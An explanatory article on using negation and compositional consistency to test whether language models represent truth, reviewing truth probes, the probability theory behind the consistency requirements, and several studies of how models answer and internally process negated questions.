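# Logical consistency under negation and composition as a test of whether language models represent truth

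## What consistency requires of answers and of internal states

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It picks up a lot of factual information in training, and researchers dispute what form that information takes. For a sentence such as "Paris is in France", the network might compute something that tracks whether the sentence is true, or something that tracks only the wording, such as how often "Paris" and "France" appear together. Logical consistency is one way to tell these apart. "Paris is not in France" differs from the original by one word but has the opposite truth value, so a model that represents the content of sentences should treat the two as opposites. It should also treat "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" as true only when it treats both halves as true, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.

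These requirements come from logic and probability theory. Researchers can check whether they hold in a model's answers and in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

### Answers, hidden states and probes

An answer must be converted to a number before it can be checked against a formula. One way is to ask the model "Is it true that Paris is in France?" and divide the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word by the total probability it assigns to "yes" and "no". Another is to have the model write out a probability. The choice matters. When Li, He and Li (2026) used both methods on the same model in *Beyond Calibration*, the errors tended in opposite directions.

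A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Successive layers then update these vectors. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a *hidden state* (many papers call it an activation), and in real models it has thousands of entries. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer. Any information about a sentence that it uses for this prediction must reach that vector, so the last token is a natural place to look for it.

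A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes a hidden state as input and outputs some property of the text. It has no access to the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person accepts a claim. For truth, a common probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h(A) and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

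$$p(A) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h(A) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights θ point in some direction in the space of hidden states. If true statements lie further along that direction than false ones, it is a *truth direction*. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, 0), which points from false to true along the first entry only. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced a probe built on this subtraction, the mass-mean probe, and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth along such a direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) later compared four kinds of probe, training each on 80% of the statements and testing on the rest. Two linear probes (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine)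 did best, and a small neural network did worse despite being more flexible. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

Probes are often graded by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers small language models, reports an AUROC of 0.938 for a single direction on one set of statements and 0.989 for a linear probe with access to the full hidden states. But AUROC depends only on how the statements are ranked. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.7 has a perfect AUROC, yet its scores for a statement and its negation always sum to 1.6 instead of 1.

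Answers and probe readings can also disagree. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured both on negated statements about geography, using d′, a sensitivity measure that is 0 for guessing and negative when judgments tend to be wrong. In the base version of the open model Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe scored 4.54, while the model's own answers scored −0.88. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the answers also scored 4.54, and the probe's score was unchanged. So a model that answers negated questions badly may still have the needed information in its hidden states.

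### The formulas and a worked example

Write p(A) for the score of sentence A, whether it comes from an answer or from a probe. *Negation consistency* is the requirement

$$p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A).$$

*Compositional consistency* covers "and" and "or":

$$\max(0,\; p(A)+p(B)-1) \;\le\; p(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p(A),\, p(B))$$

$$p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B) - p(A \text{ and } B)$$

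*Paraphrase invariance* means that two sentences with the same meaning get the same score.

The bounds on "and" (the Fréchet inequalities, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet) are easiest to see by counting. Let p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.6, and imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. A holds in 70 of them and B in 60. Both can hold in at most 60, and both must hold in at least 30, because 70 and 60 make 130 and there are only 100 possibilities. The conjunction must therefore score between 0.3 and 0.6. The exact score depends on how A and B are connected. It is 0.42 if they are independent and 0.6 if B implies A. The score for "A or B" is 1.3 minus the score for the conjunction, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.

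No narrower range follows from p(A) and p(B) alone. If both scores are 0 or 1, however, the two bounds are equal, and the formulas become the truth tables of elementary logic. An assignment of 0 or 1 to every sentence that respects "not", "and" and "or" is a *valuation*.

Now take A to be "The Rhine is longer than the Loire" and B to be "The Loire is longer than the Seine", and suppose a model produced these (invented) scores:

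| Sentence | Score | Required, given the other scores | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | | |
| B | 0.60 | | |
| The Rhine is not longer than the Loire | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The Loire is shorter than the Rhine | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the required 0.65 is itself impossible, since "A or B" can't be less probable than A. The impossible value comes from the score for "A and B". If that score were 0.55, the 0.75 for "A or B" would be exactly right. In general, the formulas can show that a set of scores is inconsistent, but not which score is wrong.

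Li and colleagues average the gap, |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|, over a whole test set. They also report the signed average, which shows the direction of the error but can hide its size, because the errors of a pair summing to 1.3 and a pair summing to 0.7 cancel out. A third figure is the share of pairs in which both scores fall on the same side of 0.5, so that a system with a yes/no threshold at 0.5 would accept, or reject, both a statement and its negation.

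Scoring every sentence 0.5 satisfies every formula above. It fails only on sentences whose score logic determines, such as "A or not A", which must get 1. A consistency figure therefore means little without an accuracy or AUROC figure beside it. Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on consistency without labels, also rewards confident scores to discourage this solution.

### The root in theories of belief

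The formulas follow from an old way of modeling belief, which represents a person's degrees of belief as numerical scores for sentences. The set of sentences must be closed under "not", "and" and "or", so if it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three conditions for such scores to be probabilities: no score is negative, every logical truth gets 1, and when two sentences can't both be true, the score of "A or B" is the sum of their scores. Negation consistency follows because "A or not A" is a logical truth and A and "not A" can't both be true, so their scores must sum to 1. Logically equivalent sentences must also get equal scores.

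The traditional argument that beliefs should obey these conditions is based on betting. Someone whose degrees of belief are 0.7 in A and 0.6 in "not A" should be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is true, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is false. Together the bets cost $1.30 and return exactly $1 whether A is true or false, so the person is certain to lose 30 cents, which corresponds to the violation in the table above.

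The philosopher James Joyce gave a second argument, which relies on accuracy and needs no bets. A score's error can be measured as its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Scores of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for its negation have a total error of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if A is true and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if A is false. Lowering both scores by 0.15 makes them consistent, since they then sum to 1, and reduces the total error to 0.405 if A is true and 0.605 if A is false.

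Both arguments concern ideally rational believers, and people fall well short of that. According to the same encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief*, equal belief in all logically equivalent sentences is a very strict demand because it requires a believer to see every logical consequence. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat coherence in language models as a matter of degree, and as one of four standards for a belief-like representation. They also require richness, meaning that if a method measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and". They doubt that betting applies to language models, since a model can't collect its winnings, and this is one of their reasons for looking at hidden states.

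### Negations, opposites and the answer "No"

Negation consistency applies only to contradictory sentences, pairs in which exactly one is true. It rests on two laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces to Aristotle. The law of non-contradiction rules out both sentences being true, so their scores can't sum to more than 1. The law of excluded middle rules out both being false, so the sum can't be less than 1.

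Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" obey only the law of non-contradiction. Soup cannot be both, but it can be neither if it is lukewarm. Scores of 0.3 for "The soup is hot" and 0.2 for "The soup is cold" are therefore consistent, whereas the same scores for "hot" and "not hot" would fall 0.5 short of the required sum of 1. Adding a negative prefix can also produce an opposite rather than a negation. An exercise in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Logic of Not* treats "She's immoral" as a wrong answer for the negation of "She's moral". In everyday English, even a sentence with "not" can express an opposite. "I don't want to go" usually conveys a wish to stay, which is stronger than the absence of a wish to leave. A model that gives "The film was not good" and "The film was bad" the same score may be following normal usage while breaking the formula, so test sets do better with plain facts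 than with evaluations. They also need to avoid sentences like "The king of France is bald", because on one long-standing view neither that sentence nor its negation is true or false.

A "not" can also apply to only part of a sentence. With the earlier scores and a conjunction at 0.42, "It is not the case that both A and B" negates the whole conjunction and must get 0.58, while "Not A, and B" must get p(B) − p(A and B) = 0.18. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous. "All the boys didn't leave", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), can mean that none left or that some stayed. CondaQA, one of the benchmarks in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), pairs each Wikipedia passage containing a negation with a paraphrase, a version in which the negation covers a different part, and a version without the negation.

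Other datasets pair opposite answers without using "not". In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Two texts that give opposite answers to one question form a *contrast pair*, as do a statement and its negation. For sentiment data, the two answers are "Positive" and "Negative". These are strict contradictories only if every review is one or the other. In the yes-or-no pairs, one text always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe can pick up that difference instead of truth.

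Negated open questions need a different test. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ask models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", with the negation worded as "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer, so no sum-to-one formula applies, but they can check whether the model's answer changes when the negation requires it to.

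### Why these relations test content

Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its truth value. A paraphrase can change the wording noticeably and keep the meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same scene. A system that scored sentences by their words would therefore tend to wrongly give "A" and "not A" similar scores and the two descriptions of the cup different ones.

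Consistency can be checked without knowing whether a statement is true, which makes it an attractive test for questions whose answers humans don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A model passes with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1, but fails with 0.9 and 0.9.

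Negation also separates truth from properties that merely accompany it. The *polarity* of a sentence is whether it is affirmative or negated, whatever its truth value. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* puts each fact into all four combinations of polarity and truth. With Paris as the example:

| Sentence | Polarity | Truth | Do city and country belong together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | affirmative | true | yes |
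| Paris is in Germany | affirmative | false | no |
| Paris is not in Germany | negated | true | no |
| Paris is not in France | negated | false | yes |

In the affirmative rows, a statement is true exactly when its terms belong together, so affirmative data alone cannot show whether a probe has learned truth or "belonging together". Negated rows separate the two properties, because a negated statement is true exactly when its terms do not belong together. A probe that had learned "belonging together" would score "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" equally high, and the two scores would add up to too much for a statement and its negation.

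Researchers can measure how much wording alone can achieve. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained predictors on short word sequences, with no access to a language model, and tested them on the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*. The predictors scored close to chance on most of the datasets. A predictor trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 in the same test on two sizes of Llama 2, so wording can't explain their success there.

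When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording-only predictor got every statement wrong, presumably because a big first number marks a true "larger than" sentence and a false "smaller than" one. In the same test, the published probe was right only 7% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter version. For two unequal numbers, exactly one of "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" is true. A probe that relies on the size of the first number scores both high or both low, so checking negation consistency reveals the error without any labels.

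## How models handle negated questions

Negation consistency is easiest to test using a model's answers, because collecting them requires no access to hidden states. Researchers have run such tests since 2019, and for years models did poorly on them.

### From fill-in-the-blank tests to chat models

Google trained BERT, an influential early language model, to fill in words masked out of a sentence. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, compared how models completed sentences with and without a negation. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". For most models and datasets, the rankings of candidate words for the two versions had a correlation above 0.85. The test was harsh in one respect, since a masked model has to put some word in the blank. BERT could learn negation when taught.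 Kassner and Schütze trained a fresh copy on an invented world of 200 subjects, in which anything that "is good" also "is not bad". It filled only 20% of the blanks correctly in sentences it hadn't seen. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it labeled every unseen sentence correctly.

Models that predict the next word had similar trouble. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had models continue sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and counted wrong continuations such as "painkiller". Larger models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The error score was 0.08 for a model with 6 billion parameters and 0.17 for GPT-3 (175 billion). In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) built 381,300 sentences from a lexical database, including pairs like "Bills are commonly part of birds" and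 "Bills are never part of birds". They called a model coherent if it gave the two sentences opposite labels, right or wrong, which is negation consistency for yes/no answers. Models without post-training labeled nearly everything true. Flan-T5, a model tuned to follow instructions, nearly always answered "False" to negated sentences. It therefore labeled 96% of those about real relations correctly (most were false), but only 6% of those with a randomly substituted word (most were true). Training on the dataset raised accuracy above 94%, but a model trained on one sentence pattern did not generalize to the others.

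The models in both 2023 papers are far behind current ones. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not last, because ChatGPT did well on some hard examples they tried. They also found that post-training helped on most classification tasks. On one set of inference problems, accuracy rose from 53% for GPT-3 to 77% for its instruction-tuned successor, although the successor was slightly worse at continuing negated sentences. Such training is now routine. The Apertus model described above did worse than chance on negated statements before this training and well after it. Larger models also no longer seem to do worse than smaller ones, at least in the one model family for which the newest study allows a comparison.

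### Repeating the answer the question rules out

That study is the October 2026 paper by Yoon and colleagues, the source of the earlier question about the capital of Spain. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, two on general facts, two on reasoning about invented people and places, and two on images. They used grammatical rules to turn each question into as many as four negated versions, one for each wording of the negation. This produced 126,756 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then screened the pairs for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation covered the whole question, and passed 105,048. "Never" caused most of the rejections because it adds a reference to time, as in "What is never the capital of India?", which is about all of history.

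The researchers asked each model the original and the negated question separately. They counted how often the model gave the same answer to both, considering only questions whose original version it had answered correctly. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked for something that is not the capital.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
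| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

These are averages over the benchmarks (only the four text-based ones for Llama and OLMo), and the rates vary a lot between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% of cases on one set of image questions and in 65% on one of the reasoning sets. In the Gemma family, repetition falls steadily as the models get larger, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues saw. When a model did change its answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases.

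Surprisingly, Gemma 3 27B, an open model of modest size, did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5. This may be because the closed models were run without reasoning, meaning they could not work through the question in writing before answering. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether reasoning was switched on. A model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" can more easily avoid the error. The figures for the two closed models therefore reflect an unknown setting, and both companies have since released stronger models.

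GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether pairs of answers, including its own answers, were the same. This probably had little effect on the results. Three of the researchers checked a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers by hand, and their majority verdict agreed with Luna's in 98% of cases.

Two patterns may help explain these errors. First, the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of the link varied from model to model. This is surprising, because a model that is sure Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to exclude. Second, models tend to give the same few answers to negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" does well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" but badly on "What is not the capital of France?". In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could check,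 repetition was more common when the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions.

### Logic or conversational convention

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" in conversation, and a person who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid". The screening instructions told Luna to ignore this oddness, and Yoon and colleagues report no human answers for comparison. Their check on the kind of answer also relies on convention, because "a banana" is logically correct and only the habits of conversation make us expect a city.

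Conventions of English usage can greatly affect how models answer negated questions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models premises such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked yes/no questions about whether a conclusion followed. They worded the negated questions in two ways, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?". These have the same literal meaning, but English speakers often use the second to invite agreement. Across this pair and a similar one using "invalid" and "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% correct with the first type of wording to 17.5% with the second, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that allowed it.

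A score of 17.5% on a yes/no question is much worse than guessing. A model would score this low if it read the question as a request for agreement, or if it ignored the word "not". The good results with "incorrect" suggest that these two models can reverse an answer when the wording is clear, which makes the first explanation more likely. They failed by the literal meaning of the question, but a person might well have answered the same way.

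A model could take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip, though the question can't be an invitation to agree. I expect this raises the repetition rates but doesn't fully explain them. If models were only correcting a slip, it shouldn't matter whether the original answer is also the model's top answer, but it does. The link with confidence is weaker evidence, because someone who knows an answer well may also be quicker to assume a slip. People can also follow strange sentences when they try. Two native speakers who checked a sample from García-Ferrero and colleagues found fewer than half of the sentences plausible, yet their true/false judgments matched the intended labels about 90% of the time. Models also make the same kind of mistake after ordinary phrases, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:".

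### Wrong answers from models that register the negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters, all without post-training, on 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an affirmative and a negated version, with one correct answer for each. For example, the correct answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and when "not" replaces "indeed", it is "dog".

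Before a model turns its predictions into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit. Write ℓ(dog) and ℓ(frog) for the two logits after a given prompt, and

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{dog}) - \ell(\text{frog}).$$

A model gets the negated prompt right if Δ is above zero, meaning that "dog" scores higher than "frog". Zhou and colleagues also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which Δ is higher after the negated prompt than after the affirmative one. Suppose the affirmative prompt gives "frog" 10 and "dog" 4, so that Δ = −6, while the negated prompt gives them 8 and 7, so that Δ = −1. The model still wrongly answers "frog", but the pair counts as sensitive because adding "not" raised Δ by 5.

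| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

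Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because any movement in the right direction counts, however small. But the movement is not an accident of word choice. When the researchers replaced the two answers with random tokens, 500 times per model, the average movement almost never matched that for the real answers (p < 0.002).

Zhou and colleagues argue that the accuracies near 50% come from a bias toward the affirmative answer rather than from guessing. Across published training snapshots of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, whereas guessing would have kept it level. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage.

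To find the source of the bias, the researchers restricted attention from a chosen later layer onward, so that each token could draw information only from itself and the first token, a start marker without content. This raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models. In Llama 3.1, restricting attention from layer 17 of 32 onward raised it from 50.5% to 67.8%. The late attention layers had apparently been adding support for "frog" because frogs are associated with amphibians, even when the prompt contained "not".

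The last column of the table somewhat overstates performance, since it gives the best result over all possible starting layers on the same prompts. Even so, about a third of the answers stayed wrong, so late attention is only part of the problem in these models.

### Suppressing Y or constructing "not Y"

To handle a negated question, a model has to combine "not" with the word it negates. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely, and a model can more or less add up their contributions. Adding them up doesn't work for "an animal that is not an amphibian", because "not" favors no particular animal and "amphibian" favors the wrong ones.

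Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could process a phrase of the form "X that is not Y", such as "animals that are not amphibians". In *suppression*, the model raises the scores of all animals and then lowers those of amphibians. In *construction*, it forms a representation of "not amphibians" that raises the scores of suitable answers, such as mammals. They traced the computation in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found evidence of both.

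In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the position of Y. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of Y to tell "not Y" from "indeed Y", and it was nearly perfect by layer 4. This shows that the information has arrived but little about how the model uses it. Adding a fixed "not" vector to the hidden state of "amphibian" would produce the same result, even though, as just explained, addition alone can't yield "dog". In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) trace logically impossible answers to the way models represent logical operators. They propose treating negation as an operation on representations instead of as another element within them.

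In the middle layers, attention carries the result from Y to the last token. Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last token in a few layers at a time. Llama 3.1's accuracy dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14 and rose when they did it around layer 17, where the harmful late attention begins. Swapping in the attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

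To see what these layers contribute, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into scores for words. When Y was "gas", the attention output raised the score for "solid". For "in Asia" it raised "America", and for "located near the ocean" it raised "inland". Using another language model to check the ten most strongly raised tokens in each of nine layers, the researchers found at least one related to "not Y" in over 80% of the examples. Among the most strongly lowered tokens, they found words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", in over 30%. They conclude that the model relies more on constructing "not Y" than on suppressing Y.

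I find the evidence that construction happens stronger than the evidence that it dominates. The 80% figure is generous, because one related token out of ninety is enough for a hit. The hits do peak at layer 14, where disabling attention does the most damage, which supports the claim that construction happens. But the comparison with suppression assumes that lowered tokens are as easy to interpret as raised ones, and they may not be. In a later step of the same study, the most strongly lowered tokens were mostly unintelligible. The comparison would miss suppression spread over many odd tokens.

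### What happens to the concept's own feature

That later step used *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Zhou and colleagues applied them to the small networks inside Llama 3.1's layers, mostly in layers 17 to 25, and looked for features that favor the correct answer more strongly when the prompt contains "not".

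For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, the researchers found a feature that promotes "Windows" and ".exe". For "not in Asia", they found one that promotes "England", "London" and "USA". These are features for things outside Y, as construction predicts. But the researchers inspected only about 20 examples by hand, with some 50 features each, and found 13 interpretable features in 8 of them. In the other examples, the features made no sense or the relevant information was in the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

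The experiment does not show whether Y's own feature turns off when Y is negated. If a text mentions "not open source", the feature for open source might stay active at those words, with the negation stored separately. This would be compatible with how easily "not Y" can be separated from "indeed Y" at that position. At the last token, the lowered scores for words related to Y suggest that the concept loses influence in at least some cases. Zhou and colleagues did not follow Y's feature through these steps. Until someone does, an active feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model represents the text as affirming it, since the text may be denying it.

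### From "not" to another city

Yoon and colleagues also traced the computation in four of their open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They started from questions on which negation had worked: the model had answered "Madrid" to the original and, say, "Paris" to the negated version. They then changed parts of the computation and measured how far the balance between the two answers moved back toward "Madrid". On this scale, 0% means no effect and 100% means the same balance as for the original question.

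Information about the negation again reaches the last token indirectly. It moves to the words that specify the type of answer, "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and from there to the last token in layers 22 to 25. Blocking only the first step shifted the balance by 15%, and blocking only the second shifted it by 22%. Blocking the direct path from "not" to the last token shifted it by only 1%.

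Adding a negation to a question changes the hidden state at the last token in much the same way whatever the question is. The average of this change over many questions is called the *negation signal*. In the middle layers, the changes for individual questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with this signal, where 1 would mean the same direction. Subtracting the signal from the hidden state of a negated question restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The signal therefore seems to carry the instruction to negate, and the later layers supply the new answer.

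This result is much weaker in other models. At layer 24, subtracting the signal restored Llama 3.1's original answers no more often than doing nothing (about 20% in both cases), and it raised the rate in Qwen3.5 only from 1% to 12%. In both models, the effect on the balance peaked at an earlier layer.

Three changes follow the signal in Gemma 3 12B:

- Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, draw less on the word "Spain", from which the model would retrieve "Madrid". In one head, the share of attention on such words fell from 36% to 9%.
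- Other heads draw more on "the capital of". They support cities in general, without favoring the particular city that the model ends up choosing.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of the small networks, promote specific candidates. They tend to promote the same ones whatever the original answer was.

When the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question, the balance moved 35% of the way back. Resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons moved it by about 2%.

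The last of the three changes explains why the model has favorite answers. The neurons promote a stock answer like "Paris" regardless of which answer the question excludes. This works unless the stock answer is the excluded one. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with an account from psychology, in which people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to rule out.

When a model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. The attention of that one head fell only from 38% to 17%. To test whether this weakness causes the errors, the researchers took questions on which Gemma 3 12B always repeated itself and doubled the changes in the 256 neurons. Repetition fell from 100% to 59%. Removing what five heads contributed from words like "Spain" reduced it only to 95%.

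The link between confidence and repetition remains partly unexplained. The selected heads did not give the original answer clearly more support in failures than in successes in any of the four models. This result doesn't support the explanation that models retrieve confident answers too strongly for the usual amount of suppression to overcome.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training, using the model's own response to negation as the target. For each pair of questions, they computed

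$$\text{target} = \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\text{logits}_{\text{negated}} - \text{logits}_{\text{original}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question. A larger β amplifies the changes caused by the negation. In the earlier example with invented logits, negating the prompt lowers "frog" from 10 to 8 and raises "dog" from 4 to 7. With β = 2, the target is 6 for "frog" and 10 for "dog", so the correct answer, "dog", has the higher logit. The method sets β higher when the model was more confident in its original answer.

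On new questions from the benchmark used for training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 58% of cases before this training and 97% after. On the other five benchmarks, the rate rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary training on example answers gave about the same rates, but mostly by teaching the model to repeat a few stock replies. On the training benchmark, the share of answers that matched the most common one in their category rose from 9% to 92%.

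### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both teams describe broadly the same sequence. Early layers attach the negation to the words it applies to, middle layers carry it to the last token, and later layers use it to produce an answer. Both also find that models suppress the unwanted answer and promote others, and that this mechanism still operates when the model answers incorrectly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to late attention, which competes with negation by promoting "frog" regardless of the "not", whereas Yoon and colleagues argue that the negation process itself is too weak or promotes the answer it should exclude. Removing the five heads had a small effect, which is some evidence against competing attention as the main cause in Gemma 3 12B. But Zhou and colleagues disabled whole layers of attention rather than five heads, so the two experiments aren't equivalent.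 Each explanation may be right for different questions.

They also differ on how much suppression and construction matter. In Gemma 3 12B, doubling the changes in the 256 neurons on questions where negation had already worked made the original answer about 3,900 times less probable and the alternative about three times less probable. The researchers had selected these neurons for favoring the alternative over the original, and the neurons do this mainly by making the original less probable, which looks more like suppression than anything Zhou and colleagues emphasize.

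Differences between the questions may account for much of this. In "an animal that is not an amphibian", the excluded concept is in the prompt, so the model can build "not amphibian" from the words there. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the excluded answer is missing from the prompt and the model must retrieve it. If the model responds to "not" by retrieving less, it loses the information about what to exclude and can only give a stock answer. The models also differ, since one team studied models without post-training and the other studied assistants. Running both sets of questions through the same model would show which difference matters.

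### What an answer can and cannot show

In a consistency test, a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks an internal representation of negation. Llama 3.1 answered half of the negated prompts wrongly, yet the negation moved its scores in the right direction in 97% of the pairs. One study disabled some layers and the other amplified existing changes, and both methods turned many wrong answers into acceptable ones without teaching the model anything new.

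A model can give a negated statement a lower score than the original and still be far from consistent. For example, if it scores a statement 0.95 and its negation 0.70, the scores add up to 1.65 instead of 1. Tests that ask models for probabilities can measure this gap, which a single answer doesn't show.

A model can answer many negated questions correctly by repeating one answer. If asked to name a city that is not a given country's capital, a model that always says "Paris" is right for every country except France. Flan-T5 did very well on false negated sentences because it called almost every negated sentence false. A good test therefore includes cases where this habit gives the wrong answer, such as the question about France or a true sentence containing "never".

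Both tracing studies also concern next-word prediction. A model can replace "Madrid" with "Paris" without representing "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. Truth probes are meant to test for that representation, but they have also had difficulty with negated statements.

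## Conjunctions, paraphrases and probabilities in models' answers

A model's answers can each look reasonable but contradict one another. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Macaw, an earlier question-answering model, answered "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?". To find such errors, researchers need several linked questions and rules for how the answers must fit together.

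### Ten linked questions about each item

Li and colleagues built such a set from 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the model reads two sentences. The label is "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The other 60 are medical research questions whose answer is affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For each label X, with Y and Z as the other two, the researchers asked three yes/no questions:

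- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?

That makes nine questions per item. The tenth asks the model to choose among the three labels.

The table gives results for two systems. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, was run without step-by-step reasoning, and its scores come from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The figures are average errors, with the signed average in brackets (negative when the left side is too small).

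| Requirement | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(X) + p(not X) = 1 | 0.064 (+0.054) | 0.293 (−0.264) |
| p(X) + p(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 (+0.004) | 0.343 (−0.327) |
| p(X) + p(Y) + p(Z) = 1 | 0.141 (+0.141) | 0.319 (−0.286) |
| p(Y or Z) = p(Y) + p(Z) | 0.138 (−0.137) | 0.158 (−0.041) |
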